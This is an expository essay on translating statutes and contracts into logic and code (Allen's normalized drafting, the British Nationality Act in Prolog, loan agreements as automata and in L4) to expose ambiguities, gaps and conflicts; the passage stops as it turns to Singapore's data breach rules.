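# Translating Statutes and Contracts into Code to Find Hidden Ambiguity

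## What translation into code can reveal about a text

Translating a legal text into code means rewriting a statute, regulation or contract in a language where every expression has one defined meaning, such as symbolic logic or a programming language. Logicians and lawyers began doing this in the 1950s, government agencies and software companies took it up later, and in the 2020s people started using language models for it. Most people who do this want a computer to apply the rules, for instance to work out a tax or check who qualifies for a benefit. But translation also exposes questions that a drafter can leave open in English without noticing, because the translator usually has to answer them to write the code. This has revealed many ambiguities, gaps and contradictions in real legislation.

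Translating a text into code doesn't always reveal its ambiguities. A translator who sees only one meaning in a sentence will code that meaning, and the resulting program will look just like the work of someone who noticed the ambiguity and chose the same meaning after careful thought.

### The vocabulary

The translated version is called a *formalization*, or encoding. For example, "A person over 65 pays no fee" might become "if age > 65 then fee = 0". *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations* (Lawsky 2024) points out that tax forms are also formalizations, because a form reduces part of the statute to arithmetic steps.

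A *reading* is one definite meaning that the words of a text allow. The sentence "Teachers and nurses with ten years' service may retire at 60" can mean that both groups need ten years' service or that only nurses do. A text contains an *ambiguity* if it allows at least two readings that give different results in at least one case. Here, the results differ for a teacher with five years' service. A translator who chooses one reading without noting that another existed makes an *unrecorded choice*.

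*Vagueness*, unlike ambiguity, creates borderline cases without a short list of readings to choose from, as when a statute offers citizenship to people "of good character". A *gap* is a case for which the text gives no result. For example, "licences issued before 1 May last one year, and licences issued after 1 May last two" omits licences issued on 1 May. A *conflict* is a case for which two rules give incompatible results and the text gives neither priority. If one rule has a tribunal sit every Monday and another closes it on public holidays, the rules conflict when a holiday falls on a Monday.

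The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart added the idea of *open texture*. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), he considers a rule that no vehicle may enter the park. A motor-car is plainly a vehicle. But if a child arrives with an electric toy car, which the lawmaker never pictured, the word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether the rule applies, because nobody has yet decided how much quiet to give up for the child's pleasure. Better drafting can't remove this kind of doubt, since new borderline cases of any general word keep arising. Hart still thought that rules had a core of clear applications. Lon Fuller, who debated him in 1958, insisted that the language of a rule could never determine an outcome by itself. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) counts their debate among the landmarks of modern jurisprudence.

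Translation into code helps little with vagueness or open texture, and it can do harm. A programmer who replaces "vehicle" with a fixed list of machines decides future cases, in Hart's phrase, "in advance, but also in the dark". Programmers usually avoid this by leaving the term undefined and treating it as an input. In Lawsky's example, the user enters the amount of a "gift" and the program doesn't define what a gift is. The documentation of L4, a formal language for describing and analysing laws and contracts before anyone builds software to run them, handles "reasonable efforts" similarly, with a chain of conditions that eventually needs an answer from a person.

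Translation into code is good at finding structural problems in a text, such as uncertainty about how its conditions combine, in what order, and which rule takes precedence. Drafters seldom intend these problems. Ma and Wilson (2021) observe in *The Legislative Recipe* that uncertainty about syntax is often inadvertent, while uncertainty about the meaning of words is often deliberate. They also warn against equating the distinction between syntax and meaning with the one between inadvertent and deliberate uncertainty, since that would reduce the difficulties of drafting to a problem that better notation could fix.

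### One sentence, two readings

Suppose a town adopts the rule "a resident who is over 65 or disabled and has a low income may claim the rebate". Let O stand for "is over 65", D for "is disabled" and L for "has a low income". The rule can be read strictly as (O or D) and L, which requires every claimant to have a low income. It can also be read generously as O or (D and L), which applies the income condition only to people who claim because of a disability. Each resident fits one of eight possible combinations of these three facts.

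| Over 65 (O) | Disabled (D) | Low income (L) | Strict: (O or D) and L | Generous: O or (D and L) | Same result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | rebate | rebate | yes |
| yes | yes | no | no rebate | rebate | **no** |
| yes | no | yes | rebate | rebate | yes |
| yes | no | no | no rebate | rebate | **no** |
| no | yes | yes | rebate | rebate | yes |
| no | yes | no | no rebate | no rebate | yes |
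| no | no | yes | no rebate | no rebate | yes |
| no | no | no | no rebate | no rebate | yes |

The readings differ in exactly two rows, which describe people over 65 whose income is not low, with or without a disability. A town official who tests the rule on a poor pensioner, a disabled worker with a low wage and a healthy thirty-year-old will therefore miss the ambiguity, and well-off pensioners will discover it later, when they apply.

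### What the translator has to supply

Translation into code can first reveal ambiguity in how conditions are grouped. The L4 documentation gives "A, B, C and D or E" as a phrase with at least four interpretations, and *Law Smells* (2021), a catalogue of problematic drafting patterns, finds many sentences in the United States Code with several instances of "and" or "or". Symbolic logic requires the writer to group such conditions, but ordinary programming languages are less strict. Python accepts "over_65 or disabled and low_income" without brackets, and by convention it groups "and" before "or". Somebody who types in the rebate rule word for word therefore gets the generous reading without a warning.

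The scope of a defined term can be similarly unclear. Jotwell, an online journal of reviews, describes Lawsky's 2017 work on "definitional scope", a problem in which the tax code's structure leaves unclear what a term refers to.

The order of steps in a calculation can change the result. "Reduce the payment by 10 percent and by $50" turns $1,000 into $850 if the percentage comes off first and $855 if the $50 does. Lawsky lists the order of calculations among the apparently unintended ambiguities in tax statutes, and says officials often cannot apply a statute until someone resolves such ambiguities.

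Code needs exact boundaries. "Over 65" could begin the day after a person's sixty-fifth birthday or on their sixty-sixth birthday. If the program stores age in whole years, "age > 65" gives the second reading, which the programmer may not have intended. "Low income" needs a figure and a rule for whether someone who earns exactly that amount qualifies.

A rule that depends on income also needs a period (last month? the last tax year?) and a unit, since the income might be the claimant's or the household's. Dates can be ambiguous too. Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code gives a surviving spouse a larger tax exclusion on the sale of a home if the sale takes place within two years of the death. In *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law*, Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024) asked what date falls two years after 29 February 2004. Java's standard date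 library returns 28 February 2006, while the date tool in Coreutils, a standard set of command-line programs, returns 1 March 2006. Neither indicates that another answer was possible. Legal systems also define months differently. Some European Community acts treat a month as 30 days, while the Indian Supreme Court has held that a month varies in length for customs purposes. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) examines rules about time intervals in a road transport regulation, which should be unambiguous but sometimes are not.

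A program has to return something for every input, so the translator must also settle the cases that the drafter forgot. When two rules cover the same facts, the translator must decide which one prevails. By convention, lawyers prefer a specific rule to a general one, a later rule to an earlier one, and an exception to the rule it qualifies. Some programming languages have a way to set such priorities built in. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) describes how Catala, a language for tax and benefit law, makes the programmer rank potentially conflicting rules before the program runs. Catala is based on default logic, in which a general rule holds unless a stated exception applies.

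Sometimes the conventions for choosing between provisions don't give an answer. Under Section 121, a married couple filing jointly can exclude up to $500,000 of the gain on their home. If they don't meet the conditions for that, they can exclude the sum of what each spouse could have excluded alone, up to $250,000 apiece. Another subsection prorates the "applicable" limit for people who fall short of the requirements but sell for certain listed reasons. Marks (2026), in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, explains that the statute doesn't make clear whether to prorate each spouse's amount separately or the $500,000 together. If one spouse qualifies in full and the other has earned half, separate proration gives $250,000 plus $125,000, or $375,000, while halving the joint figure gives $250,000. Congress enacted the whole section at once and at one level of detail, so the conventions of preferring the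 later or more specific provision don't help. The Treasury and the tax authority have chosen separate proration in their worksheets. Lawsky (2026), who analysed the case, argues in *Limiting Inconsistencies in Legal Languages* that such choices belong to Congress, the courts and the agencies, and that code should implement the law as they have resolved it.

### Three ways an ambiguity comes to light

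The simplest way translation reveals an ambiguity is that the translator notices it and asks. Someone placing the brackets in the rebate rule sees that they could go in two places and calls the person who drafted it. This catches the widest range of problems, because a human reader knows what the rule is for and can spot a reading that is grammatical but absurd, but it depends entirely on that reader's attention. The French housing benefit rules in Catala come to about 20,000 lines, including the text of the law. When Monat and colleagues later ran an automatic check on the program, they found two date computations whose outcome could depend on how the program rounds an impossible date. After extracting some durations by hand, they detected 16 more such comparisons, though ten of the problems could arise only for dates before 2023. Even a translator who notices a problem may leave no record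 of it. Lawsky remarks that tax forms sometimes resolve ambiguities and errors in the law without any hint in the forms or their instructions that these exist.

Software can also help find errors in a text. A compiler, the program that turns code into something a machine can run, may reject a rule that mixes incompatible quantities or omits a case. A test runs the formalization on invented facts and compares the answer with the one the drafter wanted. Lawsky describes an error that a test with a single invented claimant would have exposed. In 2017 Congress created a tax credit for 2018 to 2025 which, in some circumstances, went only to people earning less than the "exemption amount". At the same time it set the exemption amount for those years to $0. She writes that, read literally, the law would have let nobody claim the credit, and the tax authority had to repair the error.

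The most powerful of these tools is a *solver*, which takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. A SAT solver (for "satisfiability") works on true-or-false statements such as O, D and L. An SMT solver ("satisfiability modulo theories") also handles numbers and other kinds of data, as in "income < 20,000". Three statements make eight rows, which you can fill in by hand, but thirty make more than a billion. A solver avoids checking most of them. It guesses a value for one statement and works out what must follow. When it reaches a contradiction, it backs up and records the combination of guesses responsible, which eliminates every row containing that combination at once.

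To look for a gap, the user asks the solver for facts to which no rule applies. With the licence rule above, it would return 1 May. To look for a conflict, the user asks for facts on which two rules both apply and give incompatible results. If the solver finds that no such facts exist, this is proved for every case the formalization can describe, which no amount of testing can do. On difficult arithmetic, an SMT solver sometimes fails to return an answer. Lawsky used an automated theorem prover to help establish the inconsistency in Section 121. Before using a solver to confirm a claim, the user has to check the formalization for contradictions, because in classical logic any claim can be proved from a contradiction.

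All these tools check only the formalization, not the English. If the translator has coded the generous reading of the rebate rule, the result has no gap or conflict and passes every check, because the translator settled the ambiguity when placing the brackets. The date analysis avoids this limit only because its designers knew in advance where the readings would differ. It runs each computation once with rounding up and once with rounding down, and reports any place where the results differ. The tools can also raise false alarms. Marks mentions a provision that requires a payment of $10 beside another that requires $20. If the translator codes both as exact amounts, the solver finds a contradiction, but a lawyer would treat the $10 as a minimum, so paying $20 would satisfy both.

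The third method is comparison. Two people formalize the same text independently, and someone runs both programs on the same facts or uses a solver to search for facts that give different results. Such a set of facts is a *distinguishing case*. For the rebate, it might be a 70-year-old with no disability and a large pension. Comparison is the only one of the three methods that can expose an unrecorded choice when nobody suspects where it is. Both programs must take the same inputs, and the comparison should cover their results rather than their code, since two programs can differ in every line and still give the same result in every case.

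Comparing two translations doesn't reveal an ambiguity when both translators make the same choice. Lawyers with the same training may do this, as may two programmers who both type the rebate rule into Python as it stands. If both leave "low income" as an input, the comparison also won't reveal that the phrase is vague. Nor does disagreement prove that the text is ambiguous. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) notes that an encoding depends on the coder's style and understanding of the law's intent and context. It adds that only the judiciary can give an authentic interpretation to measure encodings against, and only for provisions that have been litigated. So a person has to check each distinguishing case against the statute and decide whether the words allow both answers. They do in the case of the wealthy pensioner. If the programs disagreed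 only because one programmer had mistyped the income limit, the words wouldn't allow both answers, and the town would need to correct the code instead of redrafting the rule.

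## Symbolic logic and logic programming, from 1957 to the 1990s

Layman Allen, a research fellow at Yale Law School, thought lawyers should borrow from symbolic logic when they draft. In *Symbolic Logic*, Allen (1957) blamed a good deal of litigation over statutes, contracts and wills on ambiguities that the drafter never intended. He accepted that drafters sometimes leave a point open on purpose, but he was concerned about small connecting words such as "if", "and" and "or", which people use without deciding exactly what they mean.

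Allen didn't expect lawyers to read formulas, so his method, which he named "systematic pulverization", breaks a sentence into simple statements in ordinary English. These go on numbered lines, joined by six fixed connectives. A single horizontal line between the conditions and the result means "if", and a double line means "if and only if". "OR" in capitals means one or the other but not both, while "&OR" allows both. A drafter can still leave the meaning ambiguous by writing a lower-case "or", but has to do so deliberately.

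### Eight readings of a sales rule

One of Allen's examples is section 65 of the Uniform Sales Act, an American model law. It lets a seller rescind a sale if the buyer hasn't received the goods, the buyer has defaulted in one of three listed ways, and the seller gives notice. Allen treats the three kinds of default as a single condition. The seller can clearly rescind when every condition is met. But if the buyer defaults before delivery and the seller never gives notice, the section can be read in two ways. The seller can't rescind if notice is essential, but some other rule may still allow it if section 65 describes only one route to rescission.

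The same doubt affects each of the three conditions, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 readings. On the loosest reading, section 65 never rules out rescission. On the strictest, it rules out rescission whenever any condition fails. Courts have a maxim for the strict approach, *expressio unius est exclusio alterius* (to name one thing is to exclude the others), but Allen cites three then-recent Illinois cases in which they wavered over whether to apply it. He preferred the loosest reading because section 61 of the same Act gives sellers another route to rescission. The notation let him list the readings, but he needed the rest of the statute to choose among them. Allen also points out that every "or" in the section is ambiguous, so there are more than eight readings.

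Allen also discusses an English will that failed because of one "or". The testator had left money to "charitable or benevolent" objects of his executors' choice, but English law let executors choose freely only among charities. In *Chichester Diocesan Fund v. Simpson* (1944), the House of Lords read "or" as offering a real alternative, which would have let the executors support benevolent causes that weren't charities. It therefore held the gift invalid. A lower-court judge had remarked that if the gift failed, the money would go to first cousins once removed, whom the testator had probably never heard of. Allen had little doubt that his method would have saved the will, because the drafter would have had to choose a symbol for "or". That seems optimistic, since a drafter who didn't know the rule about charities could have written "&OR", and the gift would still have failed.

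His method worked better on a proposal by Jerome Hall, an authority on criminal law, to replace the M'Naghten rule, the traditional test of insanity. Under Hall's rule, a person commits no crime if mental disease makes him unable to understand what he is doing and to control his conduct. To decide this, the jury considers whether the defendant could understand the physical nature and consequences of the act, and whether he could realize that it was morally wrong. When Allen tried to connect these two findings to the general rule, he found that Hall hadn't explained how they were related. If the defendant understood the act but couldn't realize that it was wrong, Hall's text gave no result. Allen filled the gap by treating either incapacity as enough to satisfy the rule, and warned in a footnote that Hall might have meant something else.

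Allen's most elaborate example revealed no defect. Sections 74 and 117 of the Internal Revenue Code use a general rule and exceptions to determine when a prize is taxable income. Allen condensed them into one "if and only if" statement with five conditions, such as whether the winner took any action to enter the contest. He listed all 32 possible combinations of these conditions and worked out the result of each under the Code and under his version, and the two agreed every time. In 16 combinations, the money isn't a prize or award, so neither version gives a result. In the other 16, the prize is taxable in seven and exempt in nine.

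Allen offered the table to persuade sceptical readers, since a proof in symbols took about 100 steps. The table shows that his shorter version is equivalent to the Code as he read it. If he had misread an exception, the same mistake could have appeared in both columns.

### Normalized drafting

Allen later simplified the layout and renamed it "normalized" drafting. In *Normalized Legal Drafting and the Query Method*, Allen and Engholm (1978) say that ambiguity in sentence structure is mostly accidental, while vagueness is mostly deliberate. Ma and Wilson would later draw much the same distinction. Normalization deals only with ambiguity in sentence structure.

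Allen and Engholm's clearest case is *State v. Hill* (1963). Louisiana had banned anonymous telephone calls in which the caller used obscene language, and the legislature later added the words "and threats of any kind whatsoever". The state conceded that Hill had made an obscene call but no specific threat. He argued that the crime now required both obscenity and threats, and the trial court dismissed the case. The state replied that the legislature had meant to widen the ban. Louisiana's Supreme Court agreed and read "and" as "or". Allen and Engholm point out that the court could have reached the same result without changing the word, because "and" can join two complete prohibitions, so that nobody may use obscene language and nobody may use threats.

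They also found an ambiguity in section 354 of the Internal Revenue Code, which exempts certain exchanges of shares and securities from tax when companies reorganize. The section consists of a general rule, a limitation, an exception, and a special provision for railroads. It's unclear from the text whether the railroad provision overrides only the exception or the limitation too. Under the limitation, the general rule doesn't apply if, for example, the investor receives securities with a larger principal amount than those given up. An investor who does this in an approved railroad reorganization therefore benefits from the rule only if the railroad provision overrides the limitation. The Treasury's regulations had settled the question in the investor's favour.

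For nine years, Allen gave law students at Michigan questions about sections of the tax code, which they read in either the original or the normalized form. Students who read the normalized form answered about 20 percent faster and 30 percent more accurately. Allen and Engholm called these results preliminary. The questions tested how well students could connect the parts of a statute, which normalization is meant to make easier, so the results don't show whether anyone became better at spotting a second reading. In 1989, Ziegler still called for "empirical verification" in the subtitle of *The Status of Normalized Drafting*. The Tennessee legislature enacted some normalized statutes, and Gray describes their history in *How Expert Systems in Legislative Drafting Might Influence the Law*.

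A drafter can normalize a bill before the vote and ask its sponsors what they want. But Allen and Engholm concede that any restatement of an enacted statute is an interpretation, and their procedure requires a written justification for every change of wording.

### The British Nationality Act in Prolog

In 1983, a group at Imperial College London translated most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The Act was new and controversial, fairly self-contained, and still free of case law. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, report that Fariba Sadri, then a student, did the translation in July and August without expert legal help. She covered about 50 of the Act's 73 pages, and the group put the complete program at about 500 rules.

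A Prolog rule has one conclusion and any number of conditions. Section 1(1) makes a person born in the United Kingdom after "commencement" (1 January 1983 or later) a British citizen if, at the time of birth, either parent is a British citizen or is settled in the country. In slightly simplified notation, the translation looks like this:

```
X acquires citizenship on date D under section 1(1) if
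    X was born in the UK, and
    D is X's date of birth, and
    D is on or after 1 January 1983, and
    X has a qualifying parent on D

X has a qualifying parent on D if
    P is a parent of X, and P is a British citizen on D

X has a qualifying parent on D if
    P is a parent of X, and P is settled in the UK on D
```

The "or" in the statute has become two rules with the same conclusion. To find out whether Peter is a citizen, Prolog starts from the conclusion and works backwards through the conditions. When it reaches one that no rule can settle, such as where Peter was born, it prompts the user for the answer. It can also print the chain of rules behind a result.

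Sadri's first version of section 1(1) concluded only that X is a British citizen. But section 1(3) lets certain children register if they aren't already citizens under subsection (1) or (2), so the program also had to record when and under which section someone became a citizen. The Act doesn't specify when citizenship begins. The group chose the date of birth for section 1(1) and, for abandoned babies, the date they were found. They admitted that the second date was only an approximation, since the Act treats these babies as if they met section 1(1), which implies citizenship from birth. They used it because nobody is likely to know an abandoned baby's exact date of birth.

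The word "parent" caused more trouble. Section 48 covers children born after their father's death, which required extra rules. Under section 50(9) a man was the father only of his legitimate children, but under section 47 a child could become legitimate when the parents later married. A man could therefore legally become a parent years after the birth, so the group had to replace "P is a parent of X" with "P is a parent of X on date D" in every rule that used it. The later sections exposed gaps in the early translation rather than faults in the Act.

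### "Unless the contrary is shown"

The group usually handled "not" with *negation as failure*, under which a program treats a statement as false if every attempt to prove it fails. This suits rules with exceptions, such as section 11(1), which made many existing citizens of the United Kingdom and Colonies into British citizens unless section 11(2) prevented it. The program tries to prove that section 11(2) applies to a person and, if it fails, applies section 11(1). This method is safe only if the program contains every fact and rule that could prove the exception. Sergot and colleagues acknowledge that in law it is "notoriously difficult" to identify all the provisions that might matter.

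Negation as failure gives the wrong result for abandoned babies. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as having been born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, the program finds no qualifying parent and derives that the baby wasn't born to one. It then treats this as proof of the contrary and denies citizenship to the child that section 1(2) protects. To avoid this, a translator has to distinguish between failing to prove that a parent qualifies and proving that neither parent does.

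Sergot and colleagues rewrote "the contrary" as a set of facts to be established. For birthplace, the program needs proof that the baby was born abroad. For parentage, it needs proof of who both parents are and that neither was a citizen or settled in the country at the time of the birth. If either parent is unknown, the baby is a citizen. The Act was too large for the group to write rules proving that someone was not a citizen or not settled, so they left those questions to the user.

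Sergot and colleagues found a gap while working through section 1(2). A baby might become a citizen because its parents are unknown, and years later it might emerge that neither parent was a citizen or settled in the country. The reason for the child's citizenship would then be gone, but the Act contains no provision for withdrawing it. They thought the drafters hadn't anticipated this case.

Conditions covering people who would have become citizens "but for" having died were also hard. The group wrote a separate set of rules for people who had died but had met every other condition. They found that the main difficulty was working out what the drafter had intended, and that coding it was easier.

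Vague terms such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English" gave little trouble, because they appear only at the lowest level of the definitions. The program can let the user decide whether they apply, or give a conditional answer such as "Peter is a citizen if he is of good character". Where the Home Secretary has discretion, the program has one rule for the standard case and another that applies only if he decides to use his power.

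The group found less ambiguity than they had expected, and wrote that they could usually identify the intended meaning "with little difficulty". This is weak evidence that the Act was clear, because the student who translated it could have overlooked other meanings, and nobody made a second translation to compare with hers. The group also tested the program only lightly, mostly on the citizenship of real and invented people.

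### Leith's objection

Philip Leith attacked the project in December 1986 in *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* (Leith, 1986). He denied that statutes contain clear rules ready to code. He argued that a rule becomes clear only after somebody has interpreted it, and that judges can interpret it differently or recognize exceptions that nobody wrote down. Leith accused the Imperial College group of "a muddled view of the legal process". He recalls in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* that the dispute reached *The Guardian* and that the journal that published his article felt the need to distance itself from it.

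Leith's objection still applies when the program leaves vague words to the user, because someone must first decide which words are vague. Negation as failure raises the same problem. When the program applies a general rule because it has found no exception, it relies on a translator's legal judgment that the Act lists all the exceptions, which a court could reject. If interpretation has to come first, the finished code can't show whether the interpretation was right. Susskind, reviewing a 1987 book on artificial intelligence and legal reasoning, made the related point that any program for solving legal problems presupposes some theory of what law is.

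Sergot's group had already limited its claims. In their 1986 article, they stressed that they were only applying rules mechanically to individual cases, not simulating legal reasoning. They also accepted that they couldn't rigorously prove a translation correct, and compared translating a law to choosing the axioms of a mathematical theory, which has to be done by trial and error. A year later, Sergot and three colleagues went further and described their next program as a formalization of "our interpretation" of the law.

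This reply concedes Leith's point that interpretation comes first, so the program can't be an authority on what the Act means. But Leith's objection doesn't undermine using code to work out what follows from a chosen interpretation. The group found the gap about abandoned babies this way, and anyone can check the gap against the Act without believing that statutes contain ready-made rules.

### The supplementary benefit rules

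*The Legal Applications of Logic Programming* (Tiscornia, 1995) describes how other researchers, mostly in Europe, also translated legislation into logic. The Imperial College group turned to a much messier text, the law on supplementary benefit, a British welfare payment for people whose other resources fell short. *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law*, by Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues, describes this work. The law filled some 600 pages, of which about 120 dealt with entitlement. Two people with no experience of such work wrote a first version of the program in around two months, without expert legal help. The group now considered the Nationality Act unusually well written by comparison.

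Regulation 9 turned out to be circular. Under paragraph (1)(a), claimants are in full-time work if they work at least 35 hours a week, unless paragraph (2) exempts them. Paragraph (2)(b) exempts certain self-employed people who are working "within the meaning of (1)(a)". A program that translates these rules directly loops forever, because each paragraph depends on the other. The circularity also makes the exemption useless, because claimants must be in full-time work to qualify for it, but they are in full-time work only if no exemption applies to them.

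The phrase therefore has to refer only to the 35 hours, not the exemptions. But it appears again later, where it seems to mean the whole of paragraph (1)(a), including the exemptions, so Bench-Capon and colleagues had to give it two definitions. They noted that standard checks on the code could detect a loop like this but couldn't show how to resolve it, and that they might have missed similar problems elsewhere.

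They also found a rule that gives more than one answer. An instalment of a capital payment counts as capital or as income depending on whether the claimant's total capital would exceed £3,000 if the instalment counted as capital. Suppose a claimant has £2,000 in other capital and receives instalments of £500 and £600. You can't classify either instalment until you have classified the other. Bench-Capon and colleagues list four possible totals that they consider consistent with the regulation.

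The regulation as quoted allows only two of these, and the equations meant to represent it allow the other two. The quoted text counts an instalment as income if the total would stay within £3,000, whereas the equations count it as income if the total would exceed £3,000.

| Instalments counted as capital | Total capital | Fits the regulation as quoted? | Fits the equations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | £2,000 | yes | no |
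| £500 only | £2,500 | no | yes |
| £600 only | £2,600 | no | yes |
| Both | £3,100 | yes | no |

Both versions are ambiguous, since each allows two totals. The official handbook for benefit clerks didn't resolve the ambiguity, apparently because claimants with two such payments never came up in practice. The equations reverse the quoted rule, so either the quotation or the equations must contain a mistake. Checking the equations alone wouldn't reveal it, because they are as coherent as the rule.

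## Contracts written as programs, from 2000 to 2025

Most of the rules in the British Nationality Act determine whether something is true of a person, such as whether she is a citizen. A contract also has to govern a sequence of events. Under a loan agreement, for example, the borrower asks for money, the lender has a day to send it, and a repayment falls due a year later. If the borrower misses the repayment, the lender can send a notice, which sets another deadline. What the borrower owes at any moment depends on which of these events have happened and in what order. Anyone who translates a contract into code therefore has to represent deadlines, broken promises and remedies as well as conditions.

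*Composing Contracts* (2000), by Simon Peyton Jones, Jean-Marc Eber and Julian Seward, describes a small set of building blocks, written in the programming language Haskell, from which a bank could assemble financial contracts and calculate their value. The block `one` is the right to receive one unit of a currency, `scale` multiplies it, `and` joins two contracts, `or` lets the holder pick one of two, and `give` swaps the parties' roles. These blocks remove a common ambiguity found in clauses such as "The seller will deliver wheat or barley", which doesn't settle who chooses. With `or` the holder always chooses, so a programmer who wants the other party to choose has to use `give`. The language handles time, but it was designed for pricing, and none of the blocks covers what happens if somebody doesn't pay.

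### A loan agreement as a table

Flood and Goodenough (2015) deal with default directly in *Contract as Automaton*. They argue that a well-written financial contract is a *deterministic finite automaton*, a machine with a finite list of states (such as "payment 1 due"), a finite list of events (such as "borrower pays $550"), a starting state, some end states, and a rule that gives exactly one next state for every combination of state and event. You can write the rule as a table with a row for each state and a column for each event.

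Their example is a short loan agreement they wrote themselves. The borrower may request $1,000 on 1 June 2014, and the lender must send it by the next day. The borrower repays $550 on 1 June 2015 and $525 on 1 June 2016. It also promises to pay its taxes and to keep its assets above its liabilities. If it misses a payment, breaks a promise or files for bankruptcy, the lender can give notice. If the borrower hasn't fixed the problem within two days, everything it still owes falls due at once, which lawyers call acceleration.

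The full table has 27 states and 20 events, or 540 cells. Flood and Goodenough also condensed the automaton into a string of 109 symbols, and 82 of these describe what happens after something goes wrong with a repayment or a promise. This part of the table covers the first payment:

| State | Due date arrives | One day passes | Lender gives notice of missed payment | Borrower pays $550 | Two days pass |
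|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment 1 accruing | Payment 1 due | – | – | – | – |
| Payment 1 due | – | Payment missed | – | Payment 2 accruing | – |
| Payment missed | – | – | Borrower notified | – | – |
| Borrower notified | – | – | – | Payment 2 accruing | Both payments accelerate |

A dash means that the event changes nothing. An automaton needs a next state for every combination of state and event, so Flood and Goodenough assume that the state stays the same unless the agreement changes it. As a result, 444 of the 540 cells contain a dash. Most are harmless. For instance, a notice of a missed payment should have no effect if no payment is due yet. But every dash is still an answer to a legal question, and some are hard to justify from the text.

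Suppose the borrower misses the payment due on 1 June 2015 but pays the $550 on 3 June, before the lender has given notice. According to the table, the contract stays in the state "payment missed" despite the late payment. If the lender then gives notice, the borrower has two days to pay the $550 again. Otherwise both payments accelerate and the borrower owes $1,075, on top of the $550 already paid.

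The text of the agreement makes this result doubtful. Under section 5, a missed payment counts as a default only if it remains uncured two days after notice, so a borrower who pays before any notice seems to avoid default. But a cure also requires the borrower to tell the lender about it, and section 10 treats lateness as "a binding failure to take such action". The agreement doesn't specifically cover a late payment that arrives before the notice, so someone filling in that cell would have to ask the parties what they wanted. Flood and Goodenough report no problem here, and the dash makes the question easy to miss.

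Another dash gives a result that the agreement clearly rules out. Suppose the borrower's liabilities come to exceed its assets, the lender gives notice on the afternoon of 31 May 2015, and the borrower fixes the problem on the morning of 2 June. The first payment's due date, 1 June, falls in between, but the table has a dash for that event while a borrower is curing a different default. After the cure, the contract returns to "payment 1 accruing" even though the due date has passed. The $550 never falls due, and if the borrower pays it anyway, the payment changes nothing. Under the prose agreement, the payment is due on 1 June regardless. The table gets this wrong because an automaton keeps no record of anything except its current state. Flood and Goodenough acknowledge that their table assumes defaults never happen simultaneously, and say that extra states could handle such combinations.

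The agreement has a gap if the borrower files for bankruptcy after requesting the money but before receiving it. In the table, the bankruptcy changes nothing, and a day later the lender is in default if it hasn't sent the $1,000. Section 5 makes bankruptcy a default, but the only consequence in section 6 is that outstanding payments fall due, and nothing is outstanding yet. The borrower's two days to cure the default would also end after the lender's deadline for sending the money. Nothing in the agreement excuses the lender, though general contract or bankruptcy law might.

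A drafter could therefore learn more from the table by leaving each cell blank until somebody finds the contract wording that fills it. Any remaining blank would be a question that the contract's prose hasn't answered. Even a full table covers only the events on its list. The loan table has columns for payments of $550, $525 and $1,075, but none for a payment of $300. The definitions of events can also be vague. Flood and Goodenough accept that their method moves much of a contract's ambiguity into these definitions, for instance into the accounting judgments behind "assets exceed liabilities".

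### The same loan in L4

Others have since encoded the same loan. One example file, hosted by SWI-Prolog and labelled preliminary, rewrites it in a logic language called LPS. Watt, Goodenough and Wong (2023), in *Deontics and Time in Contracts*, used L4. They thought the automaton was too far from the way people understand contracts, which is in terms of who must do what by when. In slightly simplified form, an L4 rule looks like this:

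```
RULE   First repayment
PARTY  Borrower
MUST   repay half the loan
ON     day 5
HENCE  Second repayment
LEST   Notice of default
```

MUST creates a duty, MAY a permission and SHANT a prohibition. HENCE names the rule that starts if the borrower complies, and LEST names the rule that starts if it doesn't. If a duty has no LEST, breaking it ends the contract in breach. Each active rule has a timer that counts down the days. Watt and colleagues ran the encoding in Maude, a language that can generate and display the possible sequences of events.

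L4 allows several rules to be active at once. When the lender sends the money, one rule requires the borrower to repay in two halves and another forbids it to breach its warranties. The repayment timer therefore keeps running while the borrower cures another default. On the facts from 31 May to 2 June, the first payment falls due in L4, as the prose requires, but not in the automaton, so these facts are a distinguishing case.

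Acceleration caused more trouble. The automaton can be in only one state, so moving to "both payments accelerate" ends the old repayment schedule. In L4, the old rules stay active beside the new duty to repay everything. Watt and colleagues say this doesn't match the intuitive reading of the agreement, and they left fixing it for later. Under section 6, acceleration only brings forward payments the borrower already owes, but the L4 encoding treats repaying half the loan and repaying the whole balance as unrelated actions.

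Making the timing explicit also changed the deadlines. L4 couldn't yet handle fixed dates, so Watt and colleagues counted deadlines from the moment each rule starts and, for simplicity, gave the borrower five days before the first repayment. In the original agreement, that repayment is due on 1 June 2015 whether the lender sends the money on 1 June or 2 June 2014, but in the L4 version it is due a day later if the lender sends the money a day later.

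All these problems lie in the encoding, and Watt and colleagues don't claim to have found a defect in the agreement. Their version also couldn't detect conflicts. If one rule required an action and another forbade the same party to take it, both stayed active and the program kept running. They hoped to use Maude's checking tools to detect such conflicts in future.

L4's designers have described more powerful checks. According to the L4 documentation, a "totality analysis" can find under-specified rules by checking whether every possible case has a result. *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (2022) describes a version of L4 in which the user writes a claim about the rules and tries to prove it, such as the claim that a given car has only one maximum speed on a given road and day. If two speed limits could apply at once, the proof would fail and reveal the conflict. These methods could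 in principle be used on a contract, but the speed limit example was written to demonstrate the language, and L4 hadn't found a defect in the loan.

### Singapore's data breach rules

L4's developers have also encoded the part of Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act that deals with data breaches. The L4 documentation's *Data Breach Notification Example* describes the encoding as the basis for a guide that would help ordinary people find out whether a breach has occurred and how quickly they must act.

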